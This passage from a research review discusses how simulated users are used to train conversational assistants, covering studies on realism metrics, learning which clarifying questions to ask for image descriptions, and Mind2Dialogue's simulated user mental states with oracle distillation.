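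The simulated user that most resembles real people isn't necessarily the most useful for training. The similarity score compares average rates of behaviour, so a simulated user could send the right share of short messages but at the wrong moments. In Overcooked, unskilled partners that played nothing like a typical person still helped an agent learn to cooperate. A simulated user that is too confused or too blunt might likewise teach an assistant to cope with difficult people. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any assistants, so they can't rule this out.

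Attempts to make prompted users more realistic show that these measures can diverge. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. Its politeness moved closer to the human rate, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice as often as people do. Its similarity score on 50 tasks also fell, from 70.9 to 64.6. The varied personalities in the training study didn't harm the assistant and may have helped it slightly.

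The two results are therefore compatible. For open-ended writing, where researchers have hundreds of thousands of recorded conversations, the study with 283 people favours the fine-tuned user. For customer service, the evidence shows that a simulated user trained on general chat is a poor substitute for a customer, but it doesn't show whether one trained on customer conversations would be too. To find out, researchers would need to train one agent with a simulated user fine-tuned on a separate set of customer-service conversations, train another with a prompted simulated customer, and have people try both agents.

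### Learning which questions to ask

Prompted simulated users can sometimes be good enough for training. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant that asks questions before writing a description for an image generator. The value of a question is how much its answer is expected to improve the result, as it was for the conversational assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built.

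M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters more than the food. Suppose the table is worth 0.8 points and the food 0.2, and the assistant would guess the table correctly 25% of the time and the food 50% of the time. Asking about the table is then worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 points, and asking about the food is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

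The training tasks came from photographs that people had described in great detail, so the researchers knew the full intent without inferring it from a conversation. They hid up to 15 details from each description and turned the rest into a short request. A language model played the user. It was given the full description and prompted to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description, with every detail counting equally.

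Training raised the average share of recovered details from 27.7% to 78.2% with simulated users who answered every question. When the assistant couldn't ask questions, the trained version did no better than the untrained one, so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guesses.

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 rounds. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The descriptions and images from the trained assistant were significantly closer to the originals. Participants also answered fewer questions, 2.8 per round instead of 4.9, and finished in 440 seconds on average instead of 534. But the questions and answers were longer, so each conversation contained more words.

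The improvement in the images was small. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, answering questions raised the average score by 0.016 with the trained assistant and by 0.0085 with the untrained one. The study doesn't establish that people were more satisfied with the images.

Still, this result shows that training with a prompted user can produce gains that carry over to people. The training may have worked because the user's part in this task is narrow. Anyone looking at the photograph can say what colour the car is, and the assistant still learns that the colour was worth asking about even if the simulated user answers too politely. In open-ended writing, the assistant also has to interpret vague complaints and changes of direction, and prompted users differ more from people in these respects. The study compared the trained assistant only with the untrained one, so training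 with a fine-tuned user might have produced a better assistant.

The simulated users were less successful as models of impatience. M R and colleagues trained a second assistant with users who stopped answering after a random number of questions. With impatient simulated users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% for the assistant trained with patient ones. Real participants stopped sooner when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had said enough. A random stopping point can't reproduce this, because it doesn't depend on what the user has communicated.

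The study with people also didn't test whether the assistant stops asking questions at the right time, because it asked one every turn until the participant wanted to stop. In simulation, when the trained assistants could end the questioning themselves, they usually did so too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details.

### Simulating what users think and feel

So far, each simulated user has had one fixed intent. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give each simulated user a written record of its goals, values, mood and trust in the assistant. A language model updates the record at every turn, so a careless reply can make the user more guarded in the next message. The records are invented to control the simulation, and Wang and colleagues don't claim the records measure real people's thoughts.

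The assistant learns by imitating replies to this user instead of from a judge's score. During the simulation, an "oracle" assistant reads the user's record before writing each reply. A second model, the student, then learns to produce the same replies from the conversation alone. The student also trains on questions and answers about the simulated users.

One of the students, based on Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 23.4% to 56.8% on a benchmark that tests whether replies respect preferences a user mentioned earlier. Students based on two other models made similar gains. Two of the three models also improved on every test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but the third, OLMo, got 7 to 8 points worse at predicting what characters in short stories would believe and do.

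Human reviewers checked 1,240 of the simulated conversations and found 98% of them coherent and consistent with the user's record. This is evidence about the quality of the training material. The reported gains come from written benchmarks, so they don't show whether real users would feel better understood.

Copying an assistant that already knows the answer also has a built-in weakness. Wang and colleagues show that the best possible student gives each reply with this probability:

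P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(record | conversation) × P(oracle's reply | conversation, record)

The sum runs over every record that fits the conversation. Suppose a user says they are thinking of quitting their job. In 60% of the simulations where this happens, the user wants reassurance, and in the other 40% they want help with a budget. The oracle always gives the right kind of help. The student can't see which user it has, so it offers reassurance 60% of the time and a budget 40% of the time, and is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always offering reassurance would be right 60% of the time, and asking what the user wants could do better than either. But the oracle never needs to ask, so the student has no examples of asking to copy. An assistant rewarded for the outcome of the whole conversation could learn to ask without examples. Wang and colleagues leave methods for actively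 drawing out people's intentions to future work.
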